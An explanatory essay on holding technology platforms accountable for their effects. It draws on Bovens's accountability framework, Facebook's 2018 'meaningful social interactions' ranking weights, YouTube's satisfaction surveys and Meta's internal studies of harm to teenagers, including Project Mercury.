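# Making technology firms responsible and accountable for the effects of their platforms

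## Taking responsibility and being held accountable

A platform is a digital service through which very many people create, share or receive content. Platforms include social media such as Instagram and TikTok, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Legislators, courts and researchers in several countries have tried to make the firms behind these services answer for how they affect their users. Their efforts involve both responsibility and accountability, which people often treat as the same thing. A firm takes responsibility when it measures the effects of its own platform and acts on what it finds. It is held accountable when it must explain those effects to an outside body that can judge them and impose consequences.

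*Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) distinguishes taking responsibility from being held accountable. Its argument, modelled on the history of public health, is that technology firms need to do both and should be judged against a public standard, meaning a rule or a level of safety or well-being set by a body answerable to the public, not by the firm.

A firm can take responsibility for the effects of its platform without being held accountable for them. Suppose a video app introduces a feature that automatically plays the next clip late at night. The firm's analysts compare teenagers who have the feature with teenagers who do not, find that it reduces their sleep, and write a memo. The managers may switch the feature off, or they may keep it because it increases the time people spend in the app. If they switch it off, the firm has taken responsibility. In either case,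 nobody has held the firm accountable, because parents, doctors and regulators never hear of the memo and would have no power to change the feature if they did.

### The parts of accountability

"Accountability" often means little more than good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, compared the concept to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He wanted it to be strict enough to settle whether a given European agency was accountable to anyone.

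On this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum, which can call for an account. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The video app case meets nearly none of these conditions. It has an actor whose conduct is in question, and the memo contains an explanation, but the analysts owed that explanation only to their own managers.

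Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it an actor is only providing information. Bovens preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Consequences include fines, vetoes, forced resignations and ruined reputations. They can also come from outside the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

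Publishing information does not meet the definition, because no particular body has to scrutinise it. Platform firms have published a good deal. Gorwa and Garton Ash's *Democratic Transparency in the Platform Society* describes a Facebook report for January to March 2019, when Facebook removed 19.4 million items under some of its rules on nudity and sexual content. Users appealed against 2.1 million of the removals, and Facebook reversed 453,000. These figures are useful, and they show that Facebook made many mistakes. But Facebook chose what to count, and no public body had set a level that the counts had to meet. The figures also count only posts, so nobody can use them to work out what happened to the people who saw those posts.

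Bovens had public bodies in mind, but his definition plausibly extends to private firms. A minister owes parliament an account because parliament delegated power to the minister, and nobody delegated power to a video app. However, Bovens himself pointed out that many forums, such as courts, never delegated power to the actors they judge. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, applied the definition to machine-learning systems and concluded that any accountability arrangement has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They added to Bovens's scheme the moral claim that people harmed by a system, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum.

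They also described obstacles to accountability. One, which Bovens also discusses, is the problem of many hands. Designers, engineers, managers and advertisers all contribute to what a user sees, so each can plausibly say that somebody else caused the harm. Another is the habit of treating software faults as unavoidable, which makes it hard to blame anyone for them. A court or regulator can get round the first obstacle by treating the firm as a single actor and leaving it to sort out blame internally. The second is harder to overcome because it requires a standard for what users are entitled to expect of a product.

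### Four combinations

A firm may measure its effects or neglect to, and others may or may not be able to hold it accountable. There are examples of all four combinations among medicines, food and cars.

Makers of modern prescription medicines both take responsibility for the effects of their products and are held accountable for them. The manufacturer tests a new drug on volunteers, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the drug may go on sale. The manufacturer does most of the testing, but the regulator decides how much harm is too much. By contrast, sellers of patent medicines in nineteenth-century America ran no trials, often kept the ingredients secret, and for most of the century faced no national regulator.

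Food companies in the United States can assess the safety of their own additives without much accountability. For nearly 70 years, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026), they have been able to decide for themselves that a new ingredient is safe and sell it without informing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Grocery Dive explains that a company can base this decision on the conclusion of a panel of scientific experts. The panel may do careful work, and the FDA can act against an ingredient that it learns is dangerous, but it may not know that the ingredient exists. In August 2026 the agency proposed to require companies to notify it. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for comments, so companies do not have to notify the FDA yet. Even under the new rule, they would not have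 to wait for its approval.

In the remaining combination, a firm is held accountable for something it has not measured. For example, a carmaker may never check its brakes for a certain fault, but a regulator can still order a recall after drivers complain and a government investigator examines the wrecked cars.

This works for brakes because a brake failure leaves evidence that an outsider can inspect. There is no such evidence when a teenager sleeps a little less. The teenager may not notice, and a doctor who did notice could not tell whether the cause was the app, homework, a noisy street or an early school bus. If a legislature forbade platforms to damage young people's sleep, the regulator could not apply the law without a way to measure that damage. Regulators in that position tend to enforce what they can see, such as whether a firm filed the right report or deleted the right post.

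Measurement without a public standard leaves the firm to judge itself. Lubin and Gilbert acknowledge that product leaders at firms such as Google and Facebook have still made real improvements without outside scrutiny, often sacrificing growth to do so. They also note that many of the people who did this work later left, some unwillingly, and publicly described the obstacles they had met. Safeguards that depend on particular employees winning internal arguments can disappear when those employees leave.

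### How to measure an effect

The effect of a platform or feature is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Prevalence is the share of users who have some condition or experience, whatever its cause. Suppose that 34% of the video app's teenage users sleep less than seven hours a night, and that 31% of them would have slept that little without the new feature. The prevalence of short sleep is then 34%, but the feature's effect is three percentage points. A critic who blamed the feature for the whole 34% would be badly wrong. Among ten million teenage users, three points is 300,000 people, so a manager would also be badly wrong to dismiss the effect because most of the tired teenagers would have been tired anyway.

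Nobody can observe the same teenagers both with and without the feature, so firms run A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen users a different version of the product and compare the groups. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, the groups start out alike on average, in sleep habits and everything else, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the feature. Platform firms run these tests all the time, mostly to learn whether a change increases use. The same tests can also measure well-being, using a set of questions or another indicator of how people are doing rather than how much they use the product.

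The method can understate harm on social platforms. If teenagers with the feature stay up late messaging friends who do not have it, the friends lose sleep too, which shrinks the measured difference between the two groups.

A/B tests can also miss harm that accumulates over many changes, each of which may do too little damage to show up in its own test. To detect this harm, a firm can use a holdout group, a set of randomly chosen users who stay on an older version for a long time. Comparing them with everyone else shows the combined effect of all the changes made since. Lubin and Gilbert report that product teams almost always keep such groups already, to measure how their work has affected engagement, meaning how much people use a product.

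How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Acute harm is injury done in a short time by one identifiable act or item of content, such as a threat sent to a particular user. A moderator can find and delete the message without needing an experiment. Structural harm is injury to a group that builds up through repeated exposure to a system. Lubin and Gilbert's examples include discrimination, loss of faith in institutions and damage to mental health. The teenagers' lost sleep is also structural harm. Every clip that kept them awake may have been harmless, so deleting clips would not help, and the harm can be seen only by comparing whole groups of people.

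Usually only the firm can make the comparison, since it alone decides which users get which version. It can also survey far more users. If 20,000 teenagers in each group answer the question about sleep, the random error in the difference between the groups (one standard error) is about half a percentage point, so an effect of three points stands out clearly. For an outside researcher who recruited 500 teenagers for each group, the error would be about three points, as large as the effect itself. The researcher would also have the bigger problem that teenagers who choose to use an app at night differ in many ways from those who do not.

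Outsiders do have partial substitutes, such as paying volunteers to leave a platform for a few weeks or comparing places that a service reached at different dates. Such studies can provide some evidence about a platform as a whole but rarely about one feature of it. Collecting data from outside has also been difficult. Writing around 2020, Gorwa and Garton Ash found that several firms had restricted or closed the interfaces through which researchers used to obtain data, and that independent collection generally broke the platforms' terms of service. The news organisation ProPublica resorted to a browser extension that let volunteers pass on the advertisements they saw on Facebook. This method shows what people saw but not how they would have fared without those advertisements.

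In an independent audit, an outside party examines whether a firm did what it was required to do. The audit's value depends largely on what the auditor may see and what the requirement was. After privacy cases in 2011 and 2012, Google and Facebook had to undergo outside privacy audits for twenty years. Gorwa and Garton Ash report that the published versions were heavily redacted, and that the settlements' weak wording left the audits with little substance. An auditor can also confirm that a firm followed its procedure exactly, even if the procedure did not address the effect that people were worried about.

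### Five questions

Bovens's definition concerns conduct, which a forum can often establish from documents and testimony. Effects are harder to establish because somebody has to measure them before anyone can judge them, and whoever controls the measurement can determine much of the judgement. Five questions make this problem clear, and they must be answered for each case in the sections that follow.

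1. Who chooses the measure? The makers of the video app could report hours watched, user satisfaction, posts removed or hours slept, and the same feature might look excellent on the first and bad on the last.

2. Who measures? The firm has the best data and the most to lose from an unwelcome result. Gorwa and Garton Ash cite a survey of American programmes that obliged companies to disclose chemical spills, which suggested that the disclosures may have been up to four times too low.

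3. Who sees the results? They may stay with a few managers, go to a regulator in confidence, reach approved researchers or become public. This is the answer that the proposed American food rule would change most, by letting the FDA know which ingredients companies have declared safe.

4. What level is unacceptable? An experiment can show that a feature pushes three more teenagers in a hundred below seven hours of sleep. It cannot show whether that is too many, which depends on how people weigh the lost sleep against the enjoyment. If no public body has settled the matter, the firm settles it by keeping the feature or dropping it.

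5. What follows if that level is crossed? The firm may have to change the product, pay a fine or compensate users, or nothing may happen. It also matters what triggers the penalty. Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook two million euros under a 2018 law on online content, and the offence was insufficient reporting. Facebook could have avoided that fine by filing a better report, with no change at all in what its platform did to anyone.

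## Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ordered the News Feed, the list of posts each user sees on opening the service. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the change would make time on Facebook better for people's well-being. No law required the change, and Facebook chose both the goal and how to measure progress towards it. The case shows what a firm can achieve when it takes responsibility but is not held accountable. Most of what the public knows about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021.

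### From time spent to meaningful interactions

Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people liked, shared or commented on them, and valued the time people spent on the service. Zuckerberg announced that product teams would aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of trying to help users find relevant content (Fortune, 2018).

A month earlier, two Facebook researchers, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), had used research to argue in *Hard Questions* that passive scrolling tends to make people feel worse and that talking with friends tends to make them feel better. In one experiment they cited, students randomly assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood that evening than students assigned to post or talk to friends there. Burke's study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University found that people who exchanged more messages, comments and posts reported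 less depression and loneliness, especially when they were in touch with close friends.

The studies Ginsberg and Burke described were respectable evidence for encouraging friends to talk to each other, but much weaker evidence for encouraging comments in general, since none tested whether people benefit from arguing under a news article. In one survey they cited, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, although the causes were unclear.

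Facebook also had a commercial motive, which at this stage supported the same action as its other motive. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and users were writing fewer posts of their own. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," an employee said in a training video.

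Facebook (2018) told investors that it had cut the time people spent on its platform by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. This fall happened in the last quarter of 2017, before the ranking changed, although people often attribute it to the new ranking. Zuckerberg said at the time that it happened because Facebook had started showing fewer viral videos.

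### How a quarrel could outrank good news

Facebook had to turn "meaningful" into numbers, and its staff did so in little more than a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes an internal note of December 2017 that gave these weights:

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for a reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or for a reshare without added text
- 15 points for a reply to an event invitation (Hagey and Horwitz give 30)
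- 30 points for a "significant" comment, message or reshare, meaning roughly one with at least five different words, or in some cases a photo or video

Facebook then adjusted the total for the relationship between the people interacting, multiplying it by 0.5 if they merely belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

To set the weights, staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. Neither the surveys nor the experiments measured well-being.

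The points were a measure of success, and the ranking software tried to increase them. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained that Facebook would predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. In simplified form, the software multiplies the chance of each interaction by its points and adds up the results.

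Suppose a user has two posts waiting. In the first, a friend announces that she has passed her driving test. In the second, another friend shares an article about banning cars from the town centre, and their mutual friends are already arguing in the comments. The scores below use invented but plausible probabilities and count friends' interactions in full.

| Interaction | Points | Chance: driving test | Score: driving test | Chance: car ban | Score: car ban |
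|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 12% | 0.60 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 0.00 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2% | 0.60 | 10% | 3.00 |
| Total | | | 1.50 | | 3.75 |

The quarrel ranks first in the News Feed, although the user is eight times as likely to like the news about the driving test. Most people would congratulate the friend in a word or two, which is too short to earn the 30 points that an insult of five different words would earn.

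The adjustment for relationships only partly prevents a quarrel from ranking above a friend's news. If the user would be arguing with strangers, the second post's score falls to about 1.1 and the friend's news ranks higher. If the others are members of the same group, the score is about 1.9 and the quarrel still ranks higher. The real system used many more signals. One, which staff called "downstream MSI" (for meaningful social interactions), raised a post's ranking if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it.

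### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked commercially. In tests that Facebook ran in August 2018, the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, but a 2019 research note that Metz saw listed time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that had risen. Staff also found that users considered posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

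That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive material was spreading best. He cited a post about things that white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti had an obvious interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found in November that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to other popular publishers.

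Political parties had also noticed the effects of the new ranking. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the party's posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of it. Parties in Spain told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

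These accounts come from politicians, who may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could explain much of the rise. Still, parties in several countries gave similar accounts, which fit what one would expect from the points.

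An experiment would have been better evidence, and Facebook could run one. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) catalogues leaked documents that include a survey based on a holdout group from 2018. But even a holdout group would probably understate this harm, because a party writes the same posts for everybody, so users with the old ranking see the angrier posts too.

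### Changing the weights

Staff proposed fixes from 2019 onwards. Early tests showed that weakening the downstream signal for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. By her account, he was open to testing the idea but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

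Facebook had introduced the measure as a stand-in for well-being. Two years later, its own researchers had evidence that trying to raise the measure promoted harmful posts, but Zuckerberg still treated a drop in it as a reason to reject a fix.

Facebook lowered the value of the "angry" reaction from 5 points at launch to 1.5 and then, in a revision planned for October 2020, to zero. Metz quotes a document in which staff said they had consulted the communications department on whether zero or half a point would be more "externally defendable". The revision probably had less effect than it appeared to. If every reaction to the car-ban article is angry, removing those points lowers its score only from 3.75 to 3.15, because most of the score comes from comments.

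In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

Facebook has defended the 2018 change as a whole. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg wrote that the company had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook, and asked whether a firm that put profit before people would do that. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Facebook set out to make people angry, but it does not explain why Facebook kept the downstream signal for most subjects after its staff had reported the problem.

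Zuckerberg also pointed out that polarization had risen in the United States while staying flat or declining in many countries where people use social media just as heavily. A company statement quoted by Fortune (2021) denied that Facebook is the primary cause of polarization. Both points may well be right, but they concern the total amount of polarization and its main cause, while the staff were asking about the effect of one way of ranking posts.

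### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube had a similar problem with a different measure. From around 2012, its managers tried to increase watch time, the time people spend watching videos, on the theory that people who watch for longer are happier. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, used company documents and published interviews to reconstruct what happened next. YouTube learned that people could watch for longer without having a good experience, and in 2015 it began surveying users about whether particular recommendations satisfied them. Its engineers then added satisfaction to the ranking alongside engagement.

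Asking people directly can reveal dissatisfaction that comment counts miss, since a furious viewer may write a long comment and still say in a survey that the video was a waste of time. However, satisfaction with a video is different from well-being. Someone may enjoy every clip they watch at two in the morning but regret the night as a whole, or enjoy a video that turns them against their neighbours. YouTube's engineers also counted clicks on the "like" button as a sign of satisfaction, which brings back some of the ambiguity the surveys were meant to remove.

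Stray's best evidence that such changes need not ruin a business also came from YouTube. When the company stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, watch time in the affected group was down half a percent after three weeks, but above its old level after three months. But this account comes from one of YouTube's own executives. Stray found no published evaluation of how either firm's new measure had affected users, and no record that either firm had consulted the people it meant to help.

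### A poor measure or a lack of outside review?

The problem with Facebook's points is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. Comments may usually be a sign of friendly contact, but the posts that attract the most comments include many quarrels. Ranking posts by predicted comments therefore favored quarrels, and would have done so even if nobody had changed what they wrote. Publishers and parties also learned what spread and produced more of it, which made comments a still worse sign of friendly contact.

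Stray proposes that a firm identify the community its product affects, involve its members, and choose a measure with their help. The firm would use the measure to judge its product teams and perhaps to steer its algorithms, then evaluate what happens to people and adapt. It would be open about every step. Stray's example of involvement is a food charity whose donors, drivers and recipient organisations helped to design the algorithm that matches donations with drivers. Nobody had tried this on a large commercial platform, and it is hard to see who would speak for three billion users. Stray worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose donors include Facebook and Google, though neither firm funded the paper.

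Facebook carried out the middle of this process but neglected the beginning and the end. It asked users which interactions they valued, but there is no sign that it asked publishers or political parties how they would respond to the new ranking. They could probably have predicted how giving a comment 30 points would change headlines and campaign posts. A measure of individual well-being would also have missed part of the harm. A Polish voter may enjoy a good argument while the country's politics gets worse, so Stray wanted firms to measure the well-being of communities as well as individuals.

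The measure was poor, but that alone cannot explain why the problem lasted. Facebook's researchers had identified it by November 2018, ten months after the launch. Yet Facebook did not fix the downstream signal for all posts on politics and health until spring 2020, and its wider retreat on political content came only in August 2021. A better measure would have prevented some of the damage, and outside review could have shortened the delay.

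Review before the launch might have achieved little. A regulator shown the plan in January 2018 would have seen a sensible goal supported by published research, and might easily have approved it. Review would have been most useful a year later, if someone outside Facebook had been able to read the staff's findings and demand a response. Review would also have been contentious. Republican leaders complained to Facebook about the new ranking in June 2018, and Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former digital strategist, called "healthy" a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. A public body that ruled on what makes a feed healthy would face the same suspicion, with better reason, because it would have state power.

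Facebook chose what to measure, and its own data scientists did the measuring. The results went to staff and executives, and the public saw them only because Haugen leaked them. Nobody set a level at which hostility or falsehood became unacceptable. The only limit on record applied to repairs, because Zuckerberg would not accept one that reduced interactions too much. No finding automatically led to action, and each repair depended on whether employees could persuade their superiors.

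Facebook has since moved away from the idea of a feed made up mainly of friends' posts. By early 2019 its ranking team had concluded that pursuing meaningful interactions no longer increased visits, and that ranking public content better would do more to increase them. Software still orders the Feed, as Facebook now calls it, by predicting how each user will respond, but many of the posts are now ones that Facebook recommends. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, which mainly measures views and viewers rather than effects, lists "Suggested For You" and the short videos called Reels among these recommendations.

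## Meta's internal studies of harm to teenagers

Facebook also owns Instagram, a photo and video app popular with teenagers. From 2019 its staff studied how Instagram might be harming them. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, did not volunteer the results. Haugen's leak in 2021 included research on teenagers and body image. In November 2023 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, told a Senate subcommittee about a survey of users' bad experiences. Court filings in 2025 described Project Mercury, an experiment in which people stopped using Facebook for a week.

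Meta disputed what all three showed. Several of its objections were sound, though some of them counted against its own claims too.

### Instagram and body image

In October 2019 Instagram's researchers showed colleagues a presentation called "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive". They had interviewed 40 teenagers in the United States and Britain and surveyed about 2,500 more online. Respondents ticked which of twelve feelings they had experienced in the past month, such as not being attractive or wanting to kill themselves. They then said whether any of these feelings had started on Instagram.

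The answers made alarming headlines two years later. Among teenagers who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling had started on Instagram. Among those who reported suicidal thoughts, 6% of Americans and 13% of Britons said the thoughts had started there. But these percentages excluded everyone who said that none of their problems had started on Instagram. In slides it annotated after the leak, Facebook estimated that excluding them had roughly doubled the figures, so the 41% should have been nearer 20%. Only 16 people in the survey traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram.

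The interviews were even weaker evidence. The researchers had picked teenagers who were already struggling, and their script included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. Yet they wrote on a slide that the teenagers had blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression "unprompted". The script makes that claim hard to rely on, though the teenagers may have raised the subject before the interviewers did.

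A month later the researchers presented a second study, "Hard Life Moments", based on a survey of 22,410 users in six countries. *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (Marsden, 2021) reproduces the slides. The researchers asked each person whether they had experienced each of six randomly chosen troubles, such as loneliness or family stress, on or off Instagram in the past 30 days. People who said yes to at least one then answered detailed questions about one of their troubles, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

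Few people reached any one of these detailed questions. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the one about body image, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. About a third of them said Instagram had made things worse. The researchers' heading for the slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", became the best-known line of the leak.

Meta's head of research replied that the figure applied only to girls who had already reported a body-image problem. The girls who answered about other troubles were much more favourable to Instagram, according to figures that Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, set out in reply to the press:

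| Trouble that teenage girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

Meta was right about the denominator, and the number of girls was also small. Even for a random sample of that size, which this was not, the margin of error on the one-in-three figure would have been at least seven percentage points either way. Lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other platforms still present the line as the finding of a survey of 22,410 users, in *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025).

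But Meta then made a similar mistake in the other direction. Raychoudhury wrote that the slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens who are struggling". Three days later the company released its annotations, in which it warned on page after page that the research could not support claims about cause. By that standard, the girls' answers cannot prove that Instagram helped or harmed them.

Teenagers know how they feel, but they are poorly placed to know why. A girl who blames Instagram for her dislike of her body might have disliked it anyway because of her classmates or her sister's magazines. Another girl might feel worse because of Instagram and never make the connection. Teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to say that Instagram made them feel worse, but they also gave more negative answers about other parts of their lives. Marsden, a psychologist, fairly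 called the studies opinion polls, but they were still useful. Body image was the only problem that more girls said Instagram made worse than said it made better, so it was a clear candidate for the firm to test in a proper experiment.

By February 2021 the researchers had surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries about appearance. Among the teenage girls, 48% said they often or always compared their looks with other people's on Instagram, and 34% felt a lot of or extreme pressure to look perfect there. This sample was far larger, but the figures show only how common these experiences were, not whether Instagram caused them.

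### A survey of bad experiences

Béjar led Facebook's work on protecting users until 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, after his teenage daughter told him about unwanted sexual advances she had received there. He worked with Instagram's researchers on a survey called Bad Emotional Experience Feedback (BEEF). In 2021, about 238,000 users answered its questions about whether they had had particular kinds of bad experience on Instagram in the previous seven days.

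Among users under 16, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances in one week. About 26% had seen hostility towards people because of their race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts.

These figures were far higher than Meta's public statistics suggested. Meta's "prevalence" figures measure the share of all views that are of content that breaks its rules, not the share of users who have an experience. For July to September 2021, Meta estimated that five or six of every 10,000 views on Instagram were of bullying or harassment. A teenager who looks at 200 posts a day sees 1,400 a week. If five in every 10,000 views are of bullying and they are scattered at random, that teenager has about a 50% chance of seeing some within the week, so both the official figure and a very high survey figure can be correct.

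The official figure also leaves out a great deal, including unwanted advances that arrive in private messages or break no rule, as when an adult stranger repeatedly tells a 14-year-old that she is pretty. Béjar argued that Instagram would not deal with such experiences until it let users report them in their own terms.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, responded that the survey covered users worldwide and did not define "unwanted advances" precisely. The second point is partly fair, since one teenager may count a clumsy compliment and another only a request for nude pictures. A tighter definition would make the number easier to compare from year to year, but not obviously more meaningful, because a 14-year-old is a reasonable judge of whether she wanted an advance.

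BEEF was better suited to its purpose than the body-image surveys because teenagers had to remember whether something had happened on Instagram that week, rather than work out what had caused a feeling. Even so, its results don't measure Instagram's effects. Some of the 13% would have been harassed on another app or at school without Instagram, and the survey did not establish how much lasting distress the advances caused. But a firm can do a lot about acute harms such as these without knowing the exact effect.

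BEEF could also count only the users whom Instagram acknowledged, and Instagram's rules bar children under 13. Béjar later told jurors that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to these children, according to ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026).

### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment to measure how Facebook and Instagram affect their users. With help from Nielsen, a market research firm, they planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using both services for a month while a comparison group carried on as normal. They would combine surveys with records of what people did on the two services and on their phones to study well-being, political polarization, news reading and social life. The researchers thought this design was much better than those of outside academics.

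The school districts' brief quotes the September 2020 slides that reported the pilot. People who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. Meta then ended the project. The brief does not give the number of people in the pilot or the size of the improvement.

Meta says it stopped the study because participants' expectations could have skewed the results. People know when they have given up Facebook, so researchers cannot offer a placebo. Those who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better because they think they should. Stone said the pilot was meant to test whether the researchers could overcome this problem. "Unfortunately, they did not," he wrote in a statement quoted by LegalReader.

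Stone added that the people who felt better were those who had believed Facebook was bad for them. That belief may have influenced their answers, or they may have held it because Facebook was in fact bad for them. The pilot could not distinguish between these explanations. Some people at Meta doubted that expectations explained everything. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, asked whether the company could attribute the whole effect to media coverage. An employee insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison.

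Researchers could have continued by recording each person's expectations beforehand, or by giving more weight to outcomes that expectations are less likely to influence, such as hours of sleep recorded by a device. Meta could also run A/B tests of changes to a feed's ranking, with well-being as the measure. Users would not know which version they had, so their expectations could not explain a difference. These tests would not measure the effect of Facebook as a whole, but they would help a product team more, because the team can change the ranking.

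One employee worried that if Meta kept bad results quiet and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company. The comparison fits the secrecy better than the evidence, because the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was strong by the 1950s, and a single week-long pilot is much weaker.

The school districts' lawyers also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if greater use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. Facebook answered "No" to both. The answer is defensible if read narrowly, since the pilot did not study teenage girls and the 2019 surveys recorded their opinions. But senators trying to learn what Facebook knew would surely have wanted to hear about the pilot and the surveys.

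### Paying people to leave

Outside researchers had already run a similar experiment. In the autumn of 2018, economists at Stanford, New York University and elsewhere recruited American Facebook users willing to leave the service for four weeks for about $100, and randomly chose which ones would do so. A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election involved nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. Some stopped using their platform for six weeks, while a comparison group stopped for only the first week. The results for users' emotional state came out in 2025.

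| Experiment | What people gave up | Improvement in well-being or mood |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Facebook for four weeks | 0.09 standard deviations |
| 2020 | Facebook for six weeks | 0.06 standard deviations |
| 2020 | Instagram for six weeks | 0.04 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. The improvements are real but small. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from the exact middle to ahead of about 54% of people, and an improvement of 0.04 would move them ahead of about 52%.

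These effects are also averages, so an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations could mean that one user in ten improved by 0.4 and the other nine did not change. In the 2020 experiment, the benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to come mainly from women under 25, although the researchers treated that finding as exploratory. None of the participants was under 18, so the experiments leave open the question that the leaked studies raised about teenagers.

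The figures could be too high or too low. Participants' expectations might inflate them, as Stone said of Project Mercury, and a bitter election campaign is probably an unusually good time to leave Facebook. But someone who leaves alone loses touch with friends who stay, so a teenager whose whole class left together might benefit more. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations. They present seven lines of evidence on whether social media is reasonably safe for children. A parent may well want a product to meet that standard even if its average effect on adults is slight.

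Meta's staff worked on the 2020 election experiment and Project Mercury in the same year, and both involved asking people to stop using the company's services. Outside academics shared control of the election research, and Meta had agreed in advance that it could not block their findings, which anyone can now read. But Meta alone controlled Project Mercury, and the public learned of it five years later from lawyers who were suing the company.

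### What Meta did with the findings

Some of the research reached Meta's top executives. In 2018 staff emailed Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, the results of a survey of 20,000 American users. The survey covered "problematic use", meaning use that people feel unable to control and that damages their sleep, work or relationships. In October 2021, on the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg, Sandberg and Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, about the bad experiences users were reporting. Mosseri met him, but Zuckerberg did not reply.

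Other findings may not have reached senior executives. Mosseri testified in August 2026 that it was "news to me" that employees had limited how much teen safety data he saw (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If he was right, a chief executive could ask in good faith for evidence of harm and receive only what employees chose to share.

Staff proposed many remedies. Around the end of 2019, a senior researcher at Instagram recommended that the company warn people about the effects of its products, such as the effect of seeing everybody else's best moments. Others suggested limiting how much material from beauty and fashion influencers users saw. Béjar wanted teenagers to have a simple way to report an unwanted advance, and he wanted product teams to have goals based on what users said they had experienced.

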